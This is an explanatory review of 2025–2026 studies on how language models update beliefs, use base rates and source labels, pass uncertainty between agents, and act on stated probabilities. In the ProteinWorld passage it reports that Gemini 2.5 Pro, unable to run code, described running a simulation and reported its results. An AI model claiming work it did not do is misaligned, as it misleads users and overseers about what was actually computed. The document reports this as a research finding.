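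In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for models to take in evidence. They measured the distance between a model's update and the one Bayes' rule requires, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often did better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' own assumptions about the world were wrong.

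In the disk detector example, if an agent believes that only 1% of healthy disks get flagged, when the true figure is 10%, Bayes' rule gives a flagged disk a 65% chance of failure. If the agent doubted this result and lowered its estimate to 30%, the estimate would be less consistent with its beliefs but closer to the correct 15.5%. Consistency is therefore most valuable when the base rate and error rates come from reliable records.

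Gupta (2025) likewise traced most of the models' errors with biased coins to poor starting assumptions rather than faulty updating. The models also gave more weight to the coin flips they saw than to a bias stated in the prompt. In a poker experiment, Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found that Llama 3.1 70B made too little use of its opponent's actions, but also severely neglected the base rate when it estimated how likely the opponent was to hold a poor hand.

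### What reasoning changes

In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal compared models' probability updates with and without step-by-step reasoning. They first tested whether models' probabilities obey three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, a narrower event shouldn't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. For each rule, they gave 10 sets of forecasting questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older, non-reasoning Qwen2.5 32B.

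When each question came in a separate chat, the models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini with low reasoning gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 123%. When all the related questions came in one chat, the rate of violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma.

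These tests exaggerate the problem somewhat. Filbry and colleagues counted violations of any size and used a temperature of 0.7, so some differences may be ordinary variation between runs. One pair of questions also wasn't fully equivalent, because a court can "block" a rule temporarily without "striking it down". But in a single chat, a model can look at its earlier answer and subtract it from one. An agent that makes related forecasts in separate sessions couldn't do this unless it kept a record.

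Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two environments. In 20 Questions, the model tried to identify an animal through yes-or-no questions, and the researchers checked its beliefs against its own estimates of how well each animal would fit the answers. In ProteinWorld, the model identified one of eight proteins from experimental results. The prompt gave the starting probability of each protein and all the figures needed for Bayes' rule. The proteins were invented, so a model couldn't have memorized the answers.

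All five open models tested without reasoning did poorly in both environments. By the end, they gave the correct answer a probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. In a small ProteinWorld example with equal starting probabilities, Gemma 4 31B favored the right protein but greatly underweighted the evidence. It gave that protein 64% and the other 36%, when the correct figures were 97% and 3%.

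With reasoning on, Gemma got this example exactly right. The three models that could reason came close to the correct probabilities throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal agent. Reasoning also helped all three in 20 Questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to 10 questions. The remaining ProteinWorld errors mostly came from arithmetic slips or from the model running out of space before finishing. The models also spent thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) rechecking answers that were already correct, which could use a lot of compute in an agent that makes many updates.

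Reasoning alone wasn't enough in a harder version of ProteinWorld, where no simple formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run code. Its output correctly noted that the problem required a computer simulation, but then described running one and reported results. The table compares its answers in one example.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Correct |
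|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

The zeros are especially harmful because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, however strong the later evidence. When Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct figures. Gemma couldn't run code, so it approximated the answer.

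Other experiments support the benefit of reasoning but suggest it has limits. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that extended reasoning greatly improved how models drew conclusions from evidence, but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to collect. Model size also had mixed effects in *BayesBench*, where Samanta (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models were better at inferring the hidden facts behind a series of observations, but not reliably better at using those facts to predict an outcome.

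### Can models give the base rate too much weight?

Most of this research tests whether models use the base rate too little. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found errors in both directions. He asked six open base models, and versions of them trained further as assistants, whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Some prompts also stated what share of the texts came from an AI. If that share rises from 20% to 50%, the odds that a text came from an AI quadruple, and the odds in the model's answer should too. The base models' odds changed too little, while those of most of the assistant versions changed too much.

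The assistant versions thus gave the base rate too much weight, as an agent does when it counts the base rate twice. But they were combining it with their own impression of a text, not with a posterior probability from a tool. They were also poor at telling the two kinds of text apart, so they may use base rates differently on tasks they do well.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, studied a different kind of double counting, in which a model treats copies of one report as separate evidence. Each problem gave a base rate of 25%, 50% or 75% and six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was correct 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports raise a 50% probability to about 86% if they are independent, but only to 65% if they are copies of a single report. The prompt disclosed how closely the reports from each source depended on one another.

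The researchers compared four recent models' answers with and without an instruction to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 problems. This raised their average squared error by 0.044, about as much as following it perfectly would. Their answers without the instruction must therefore have been almost exactly right. This is the strongest evidence that recent models can combine a stated base rate with other evidence when the prompt supplies every number.

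The instruction to guard against double counting hurt the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were independent but helped it when they were copies, which suggests the model had been giving the copies too much weight. A general instruction of this kind can therefore help or harm, depending on the model and on what the numbers already include.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct test of whether models apply a base rate again to a posterior probability that already includes it. The closest human evidence is Bilgin and Brenner's finding that the perceived base rate still influenced how people read low posterior probabilities. Shao and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest models could avoid counting the base rate twice if the tool's number came with an explanation. Their behavior is harder to predict when the tool returns only "15.5% risk" and a note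 elsewhere in the prompt says that only 2% of disks fail.

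## Does it matter who or what supplied the number?

An agent can receive an estimate of a 12% chance of disk failure from several sources. A user might type it in a message, a disk monitor might return it in structured output as "failure_probability: 0.12", or another agent might mention it in a summary of its work. The monitor's estimate might also come with a record of its past forecasts and their outcomes, which the receiving agent can use to check how reliable the monitor is.

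### When the source should count

The best reason to adjust a number is its source's track record, for example if only 6% of the disks that a monitor gave a 12% chance of failure went on to fail. A known bias also justifies adjusting it, as when a company that sells backups tends to overstate the risk. The agent also needs to know whether the number already includes the base rate.

A source's name or job title is weaker evidence than its track record. An agent that knows nothing else may reasonably trust an engineer's estimate more than a stranger's, but the job title should add little once the agent has a long record of how often each has been right. If a user pastes the monitor's 12% into the chat, the agent should treat it as if it had come directly from the monitor, unless it has reason to suspect a mistake or an edit.

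People do respond to source labels. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated the quality of AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labeled "Expert" than when it was unlabeled.

### Experts and algorithms

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested how models respond to such labels. They ran their main experiments in mid-2024 on eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. None is a reasoning model, and all answered directly.

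The models first rated how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. The prompt included no information about how well either performed. All eight models gave the human higher trust ratings on average, by 5 (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 31 (Llama 3 70B) points out of 100. The gap shrank when the prompt used "expert algorithm" instead of "algorithm" and grew when it used "LLM agent".

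For six of the tasks, the models then bet $100 on whether the human or the algorithm would get the next prediction right. Each prompt listed ten past predictions from each, with the actual outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was more accurate in half of the prompts, and the algorithm in the other half. The models still bet on the algorithm more often than on the human in every task, and did so about 70% of the time when the predictions were about student performance or repeat offending.

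A general belief that algorithms are accurate could hardly justify betting on an algorithm that has done worse than a human. Suppose an agent starts with no opinion about either predictor, then sees the human get nine out of ten predictions right and the algorithm five out of ten. It should expect the human to be right about 83% of the time and the algorithm 50%. It would prefer the algorithm only if it had earlier evidence equivalent to seeing the algorithm make more than 60 other predictions with 90% accuracy.

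The newer models did much better. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The table shows how often models bet on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Models | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, mid-2024 | 31% | 78% |
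| Larger, mid-2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The original pattern therefore did not hold. The bets may still slightly favor the algorithm, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.06). The trust ratings changed direction. The average gap was close to zero for five of the six models and favored the algorithm for GPT-5, and all six rated the algorithm above the human more often than expected by chance. Bo and colleagues do not give reasoning settings for the newer models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models working through the record before betting.

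When the older models chose between two algorithms with neutral names, they had no consistent preference, so the human and algorithm labels probably caused the original bias. But the predictions were all yes or no, so the experiment tests whether a model uses a track record, not whether it reads "12%" differently when an expert gives it.

### Labels on numeric forecasts

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, gave GPT-4 numeric predictions from two sources and asked it to combine them. The prompts labeled the sources as human or machine learning, or left them unidentified, and included each source's result from the previous round. The researchers measured the weight GPT-4 gave each source by how close its final answer was to that source's prediction. For example, if an engineer's prediction is 10%, a monitor's is 20% and the model's final answer is 13%, the engineer's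 weight is 7/(3 + 7), or 70%.

When both sources made large errors, labeling a source as human lowered its weight by about 1.5 points out of 100 compared with leaving it unidentified. This effect is small, about the same as that of five extra units of error in the previous round. Labeling a source as a machine made no clear difference. GPT-4's trust ratings didn't differ clearly between the labels, so asking a model which source it trusts may not reveal which one it uses.

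The paper's abstract also reports that the model punished human errors more severely than machine errors, but the regression for this case doesn't support that. Each extra unit of error reduced the weight given to a human source by 0.289 points and to a machine source by 0.301. The analysis adjusts for past errors, which is a weaker test than showing the model identical predictions under different labels.

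Experiments that hold a forecast fixed and change only its label are very rare. The studies by Feng and colleagues and Bo and colleagues appear to be the closest, but in neither did a model act on one stated probability under several labels. Neither study compared a number in a user's message with the same number in a tool's output.

There is more evidence on labels attached to other kinds of information:

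- *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 agent models that chose products, hotels and research papers. Relabeling an item with a preferred source made the models choose it more often. When the better item came from a source the models disliked and the worse one from a source they preferred, they chose the worse one about two-thirds of the time.
- *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting facts. Overall, they preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals or social media users.
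- *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models often treated a news source described as a certain number of years old differently from one "established in" the corresponding year.

Some of these preferences may be sensible, since a government agency is often a better source than a stranger. Responding differently to the same age stated in two ways is harder to defend. *Source Preference in the Wild* also found that supplying missing information about the items weakened the preference, which suggests that models rely on labels partly to make up for what they haven't been told.

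### Giving an agent explicit probabilities

An agent without a forecast has to judge the odds itself. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested what changes when the prompt states the odds. They used only Qwen3-8B, a small model that can answer with or without step-by-step reasoning.

In the simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can commit to a box immediately or check boxes first, but each check shrinks the prize. In one example, the boxes had a 4%, 68% and 28% chance of containing the prize, and each check cut the prize to a fifth of its previous value. Committing to the 68% box immediately earns 0.68 of the original prize on average, while checking first can never earn more than 0.2. Without reasoning, the model checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then chose the third, a strategy that earns about 0.05 on average.

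The table gives results for 100 such problems. The ideal player knows the probabilities and earns 0.649 on average.

| Probabilities in the prompt | Reasoning | Matched the ideal player | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | On | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | Off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | On | 94% | 0.625 |

The rise from 23% to 94% partly reflects missing information, because a model without the probabilities can't reliably match a player who has them. The rise from 20% to 94% is more informative because the model had the same numbers both times but used them well only when it could reason first.

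The gains were much smaller in more realistic tasks. Ding and colleagues gave the agent 1,000 questions about obscure facts, which it could answer from memory or after searching. Correct answers earned a reward that shrank with each search. When the agent was also given the model's own confidence, corrected using its results on other questions, the average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293.

In a coding task, the agent had to work out a data file's format and could test guesses at a cost. A small separate program estimated the likely formats from the file's name. Giving the agent these probabilities raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Among agents trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, the average was 0.268 with the probabilities and 0.259 without them, but this difference was statistically clear in only two of the four cost settings.

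The quality of the supplied numbers mattered too. When Ding and colleagues swapped the probabilities so that the wrong formats got 95%, the reward fell to 0.203, well below what the trained agent earned with no probabilities. Even moderately noisy estimates gave only 0.251. Supplying probabilities can therefore do harm if the agent cannot tell that their source is poor. Moving the decision rule into code would not fix this, because the code would use the same bad numbers.

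### What gets lost between agents

Suppose one agent looks up a disk's forecast but can't tell which of two log entries is the right one. One gives a 2% chance of failure and the other 22%. If each is equally likely to be the right entry, the overall chance is 12% and the backup is worth buying. But if the agent picks the first entry and passes on only "2% chance of failure", the next agent will skip the backup.

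In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for this kind of loss, in which a shaky decision looks reliable once it is in a tidy format. In their example, an agent choosing among three search queries sends the same one whether its probabilities are 95%, 3% and 2% or 36%, 34% and 30%. The search tool and any later agent receive no sign of the difference.

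They then tested how much of the original uncertainty a later component could recover. Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answered each general-knowledge question 20 times using web search. The researchers counted it as uncertain about a question if its answers varied widely in meaning. They used a predictor to try to identify the uncertain cases from what the model passed on. The score is the chance that the predictor ranks an uncertain case above a more certain one, so guessing would give 0.5.

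| Information passed on | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 |
| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 |

This result doesn't show that numbers are inherently poor at conveying doubt, because the researchers defined uncertainty by a numerical measure of how much the answers varied. A score that accurately matched this measure would have done very well. The predictor also only had to detect uncertainty, not use it to make a better decision.

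Even an accurate probability doesn't show how much data it is based on, which a later agent needs to know to update it. A 12% failure rate might come from 3 failures among 25 disks or from 1,200 among 10,000. If 10 of the next 25 disks fail, the first estimate should rise to 26% and the second only to 12.1%. An agent that receives only "12%" can't tell which revision is right. A tool can avoid this by returning the number of disks along with the percentage.

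In *LProp* (November 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tried passing on data from the model's internal state together with the alternative answers and their probabilities. With Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B, this gave better final answers than four other methods in all eight combinations of model and question set. However, this method requires access to the model's internal state, which companies often don't provide for commercial models.

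*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) measures the inherited doubt directly. It divides the uncertainty at each step into the part that would remain if all earlier decisions were fixed and the inherited part, which comes from not knowing what those decisions should have been. In the disk example, the 2% chance of failure assumes the first agent picked the right entry, and doubt about that choice is the inherited part. The method repeats decisions at each step to see how much they vary, which requires extra runs. On models including GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek-V3, it predicted errors better than methods designed for single answers.

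### Do tools make agents overconfident?

An agent can also become too confident as it gathers information. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, January 2026) distinguishes evidence tools, such as web search, from verification tools, such as a program that runs code. Its pilot study tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small conversational model, without tools, with a tool it was told how to use, and after reinforcement learning with that tool. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three setups.

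| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool | Tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 mathematics, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The model was more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search results are noisy but the model treats them as useful information, whereas running code gives it definite feedback. The model also used the two tools on different kinds of questions, which may explain part of the difference.

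Some increase in confidence with search was reasonable, because the model's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% with search and training. The increase therefore doesn't prove that its confidence became less accurate overall. The model was still badly overconfident with search, at 95% confidence in its wrong answers, but that figure was already 88% without search.

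*TimeSeek* (2026), a later study of forecasting agents, found that search improved forecasts about economics and sports but often made no difference or did harm for politics, science and technology. An agent that receives forecasts from a searching agent therefore can't discount them all by the same amount.

An agent also can't simply trust another agent's confidence score. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, August 2026) tested how well several kinds of score predicted which runs would succeed when five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3, used tools to work on multistep tasks. Repeating a run and checking for agreement often worked best. Among methods that needed little compute, asking the model to assess its own run was usually best. No kind of score was reliable for every model and task.

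Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that accurate confidence at each step wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of going right. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time. If the steps always fail together, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if exactly one step fails in every run, it never succeeds. They tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that errors at different steps were related, and that averaging over whole runs could hide overconfidence in the later steps.

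## Do an agent's actions follow the probability it holds?

An agent with a reliable probability can still fail to act on it. Researchers usually test this by asking a model how likely an event is, then giving it a decision that depends on that event. In the disk example, a model that estimates a 12% risk should buy the backup.

These tests use elicited probabilities, so only some of their findings apply to a number that a user or tool supplies. In both cases the agent has to compare a probability with a threshold, and a model that does this well with its own estimate can probably do it with a monitor's. But the possible causes of a mismatch between probability and action are different. An elicited probability may not accurately report the estimate that guides the model's choices, so the error may be in the report rather than the choice. A monitor's 12% is stated in the prompt, but the agent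 may have good reason to adjust it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single hidden number could explain a model's answers to many questions about one case. They used nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether players in the party game Werewolf were secretly werewolves, and which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

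Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case: one with a numerical probability, two with a multiple-choice answer about the likelihood, and 13 with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Every prompt included an instruction to give the reasoning first.

Suppose a model estimates a patient's chance of kidney disease at 15%, calls the disease "somewhat unlikely", and recommends screening when the threshold is 10% but not when it is 20%. A single hidden probability of about 15% explains all four answers. If the model instead recommended screening at the 20% threshold but not at 10%, no single probability could explain both decisions.

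Real answers vary from run to run, so Smolin and Wilder related the hidden value to the chance of acting:

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of the hidden value.

The model's threshold is the hidden value at which it acts half the time, and β measures how sharply its choices change around that point. Two models could both have the right threshold for the disk, 10%. At a hidden value of 12%, the one with a β of 1 would buy the backup 55% of the time, while the one with a β of 10 would buy it 89% of the time.

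For the most capable models, the hidden value predicted answers that the researchers had held back. Given two cases with different answers, it ranked them correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden values per case did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the numerical probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking a strong model for a probability is a good way to learn what guides its choices.

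The estimate also depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in the answers. An agent that gives a probability in one run and acts in another may therefore use two different estimates. A monitor's figure should reduce this problem, because both runs start from the same number.

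### The same threshold in three forms

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets of three. In each set, one prompt gave the threshold directly, one offered a bet, and one said how bad a miss was compared with a false alarm. A bet that wins r points when the event happens and loses one point when it doesn't has the same threshold, 1/(1 + r), as a decision in which a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm.

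| Threshold | Equivalent bet | Equivalent error costs |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | A miss is 2 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | A miss is 4 times as bad |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | A miss is 9 times as bad |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | A miss is 19 times as bad |

Smolin and Wilder estimated the probability threshold each model used. GPT-5.6 Terra's was close to the correct one in all three forms, Qwen3 32B's was further off, and Gemma 3 4B's was the furthest. The weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act in the other two forms.

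Besides risk aversion, the change of task could explain some of this caution. A model that thinks screening is cheap and kidney disease is serious might screen a patient at a lower probability than the prompt specifies, although it would then be failing to follow the stated costs. It would have no such reason to accept a bet that the patient has the disease, because accepting the bet doesn't get the patient screened.

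Smolin and Wilder also fitted one rule to two of the three forms and used it to predict choices in the third, then did the same with the three subject areas. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the weaker ones. A strong model's choice can therefore be predicted mostly from its probability and the threshold in the prompt.

### Following an instructed threshold without reasoning

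Older models that answered directly did much worse with thresholds. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The prompt told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a given level, and otherwise to ask for help. The level ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The models had to reply with only a single digit.

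The researchers measured confidence from the probability each model gave its chosen answer when it had no option to ask for help. They rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on other questions. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to asking for help when the required level passed its confidence. GPT-4o's choices instead fitted this rule, apart from a small adjustment for difficulty:

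switching point = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or ask for help at a required confidence level of 46%. When it was 90% confident, this switching point rose to 64%. GPT-4o was too cautious overall, and its switching point moved by 1.8 points, instead of one, for each extra point of confidence. The switching point moved by 1.49 points for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

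Some of the error may come from the rescaling, because a model told to judge its own confidence might not arrive at the researchers' figure. But the wording of the instruction clearly mattered. With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma asked for help in under 5% of cases until the required level reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 made Gemma ask for help more than 80% of the time when the required level was 100%.

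The researchers also changed Gemma's confidence directly, in a version of the task with no numerical threshold. They found the difference between its internal states in high- and low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered. Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something like confidence causes the choice rather than merely accompanying it. However, the researchers had defined high-confidence cases partly by the low probability Gemma gave to declining, so the change may also have directly altered how likely it was to decline.

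### When an action gives away more than the probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use two tests without setting a threshold. The tests apply however heavily a model weighs each kind of error, so they are useful when an agent's weighting is unknown.

One test is whether an agent's action and elicited probability together predict the outcome better than the probability alone. Suppose an agent gives 100 disks the same 12% risk of failure but backs up only half of them. If the probability reflects everything the agent knows about the disks, the two halves should fail at about the same rate. If the backed-up disks fail more often, the agent chose them using information that its probability didn't reflect.

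The other test checks whether choices shift in one direction as the probability rises. An agent that backed up most disks at 10%, few at 20% and most again at 30% would fail, since no fixed set of costs could justify that pattern.

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and the conversational model Llama 4 Scout. Each task had 200 patients, and the models answered five times for each patient. The models gave the probability in one chat and the decision in another, where they could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

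In all 16 combinations of model and task, the action carried some information about the patient's true condition beyond what the elicited probability provided. The researchers measured this by predicting the condition from the probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the average squared error of the prediction.

| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% interval |
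|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The averages don't show how much the reduction varied between tasks. For diabetes, it was about 30% for Llama but below 1% for the other models. For heart disease, it was at least 9.9% in every case and reached 22.4% for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 did about equally well at both reasoning levels.

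These gaps can appear even when a model isn't withholding information. If it rounds a 12% estimate to 10%, or reaches slightly different estimates in the two chats, its action is a second imperfect measure of the same information, and two imperfect measures usually predict an outcome better than one.

The models did better on the second test. Choices shifted steadily with probability in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the results were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed level as the probability rose but never moved the wrong way. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed, by a small margin.

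An agent can pass both tests and still use the wrong threshold, such as 50% for the backup.

The first test also needs care when the probability comes from a tool. If the agent has read a report of strange noises that the monitor didn't take into account, its choices should predict failure better than the monitor's number does. The extra information in its choices would then be a sign of good judgment.

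### Bets against a model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report the most negative findings in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models, on 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model first gave its forecast. In a separate prompt, it was given a market probability for the same event and bet part of an imaginary $100.

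A model should bet on an event if it thinks the event is more likely than the market does. Each model bet on the side its own forecast favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more than half the time. In the version that rewarded careful bet sizes, most models' bets were further from the best bet, given their own forecasts, than a bet of zero.

The same models had done well on an easier version about a fair coin. When the market gave heads a 25% chance, for example, the right bet was heads. All but Gemma 2 9B chose the right side in every version, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amount. A fair coin leaves little doubt that the chance is 50%, so the coin task is closer to using a supplied probability. Most of these models could evidently compare a probability with a price when the probability was clear.

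The forecasting task gave the models more chances to revise their estimates. The first prompt didn't show the market probability, and the second told the model to form its own estimate again before betting. A model that had said 60% might lower its estimate after seeing a market probability of 45%. Moving partway toward the market wouldn't justify switching sides, because any estimate above 45% favors the same bet. But a new round of reasoning could produce an estimate below 45%, and the bet would then follow that new estimate.

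The bets also agreed with each other much better than with the forecasts. When Pal and colleagues ran the task with two different betting goals, the sides that models chose had a correlation of around 90%. This suggests that the betting prompt produced fairly stable judgments that differed from the forecasts. The wording may have contributed to the difference, since the researchers' sample prompt for a forecast includes one worked example, a bet on "Yes", while their coin prompt has one example for each side. Asking for a probability again in the same reply as the bet would show whether the model had changed its estimate or had failed to act on it.

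Two further experiments had no market price. In the first, models could use a search tool that always gave correct answers, and the prompt told them to use it only if they were unsure. Most searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and for Mistral Small's stated confidence it was close to zero. In the second, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o was usually more likely to defend answers it was confident in, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less consistent.

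Models whose confidence better matched their accuracy did not reliably act more consistently with that confidence. The correlation between these two kinds of match averaged only 0.17 across the experiments. With just seven models that figure is imprecise, but it gives no reason to assume that improving an agent's forecasts will also bring its actions into line with them.

### Contracts, drones and patients

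Models look much more consistent when they give a probability immediately before they decide. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models contracts to write short computer programs. A model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one, so a model trying to maximize its average profit should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran with built-in reasoning off.

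Each model received nine contracts in a row and learned the result of each one it accepted. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and then its decision on the same line. Barkan and colleagues then looked for the probability threshold that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined, allowing a different threshold for each level of accumulated profit. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions.

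Fitting a threshold to a model's decisions can't show that the model used the right threshold. A model that accepts almost everything is also easy to fit, since a threshold near zero predicts most of its decisions. Still, the models' probabilities strongly predicted their choices, and their mistakes came mainly from overconfidence. The researchers picked the contracts so that each model could complete half of them, but every model expected to succeed more often than that.

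The models were also risk averse: they needed better than a 50% chance of success to accept a contract. A model that is indifferent between accepting and declining at a 70% chance, for instance, weighs losing a dollar 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as heavily as gaining one. The prompt may have encouraged this caution, since it instructed models to decline any contract they weren't confident about. Caution made up for overconfidence in one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which remained highly overconfident after several failures but learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose.

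*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether caution carries over from one kind of task to another. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, steered a drone through wind, decided how urgently patients needed treatment, and invested money. In each task, the models rated the risk from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels from cautious to aggressive. The researchers also had 100 people do the same tasks. The methods section doesn't list the models' reasoning settings.

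When a model gave similar risk ratings, it usually made the same decision, from about 80% of the time for Grok 4 to almost 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models differed less from one another than people did.

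The order of the models can stay the same even if each model acts at different levels of risk in different tasks. All five could, for example, be more cautious with patients than with investments, and Sun and colleagues did find that thresholds varied between tasks. The ratings also weren't probabilities. A rating of 80 could mean that harm is likely or that it would be severe, and in the drone task the models gave their ratings only after the flight was over.

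### Why the verdicts differ

The experiments reach different conclusions partly because they ask for the probability at different times and compare the action with different standards.

| Researchers | When the model gave its probability or rating | What its choices had to match |
|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Separate reply | A threshold set by the prompt |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Before the option to ask for help existed | A threshold set by the prompt |
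| Yamin and colleagues | Separate chat | Any consistent set of costs |
| Pal and colleagues | Before it saw the market probability | The favorable side of the market |
| Barkan and colleagues | Same reply, just before deciding | A threshold fitted to its own choices |
| Sun and colleagues | Same trial | A pattern fitted to its own choices |

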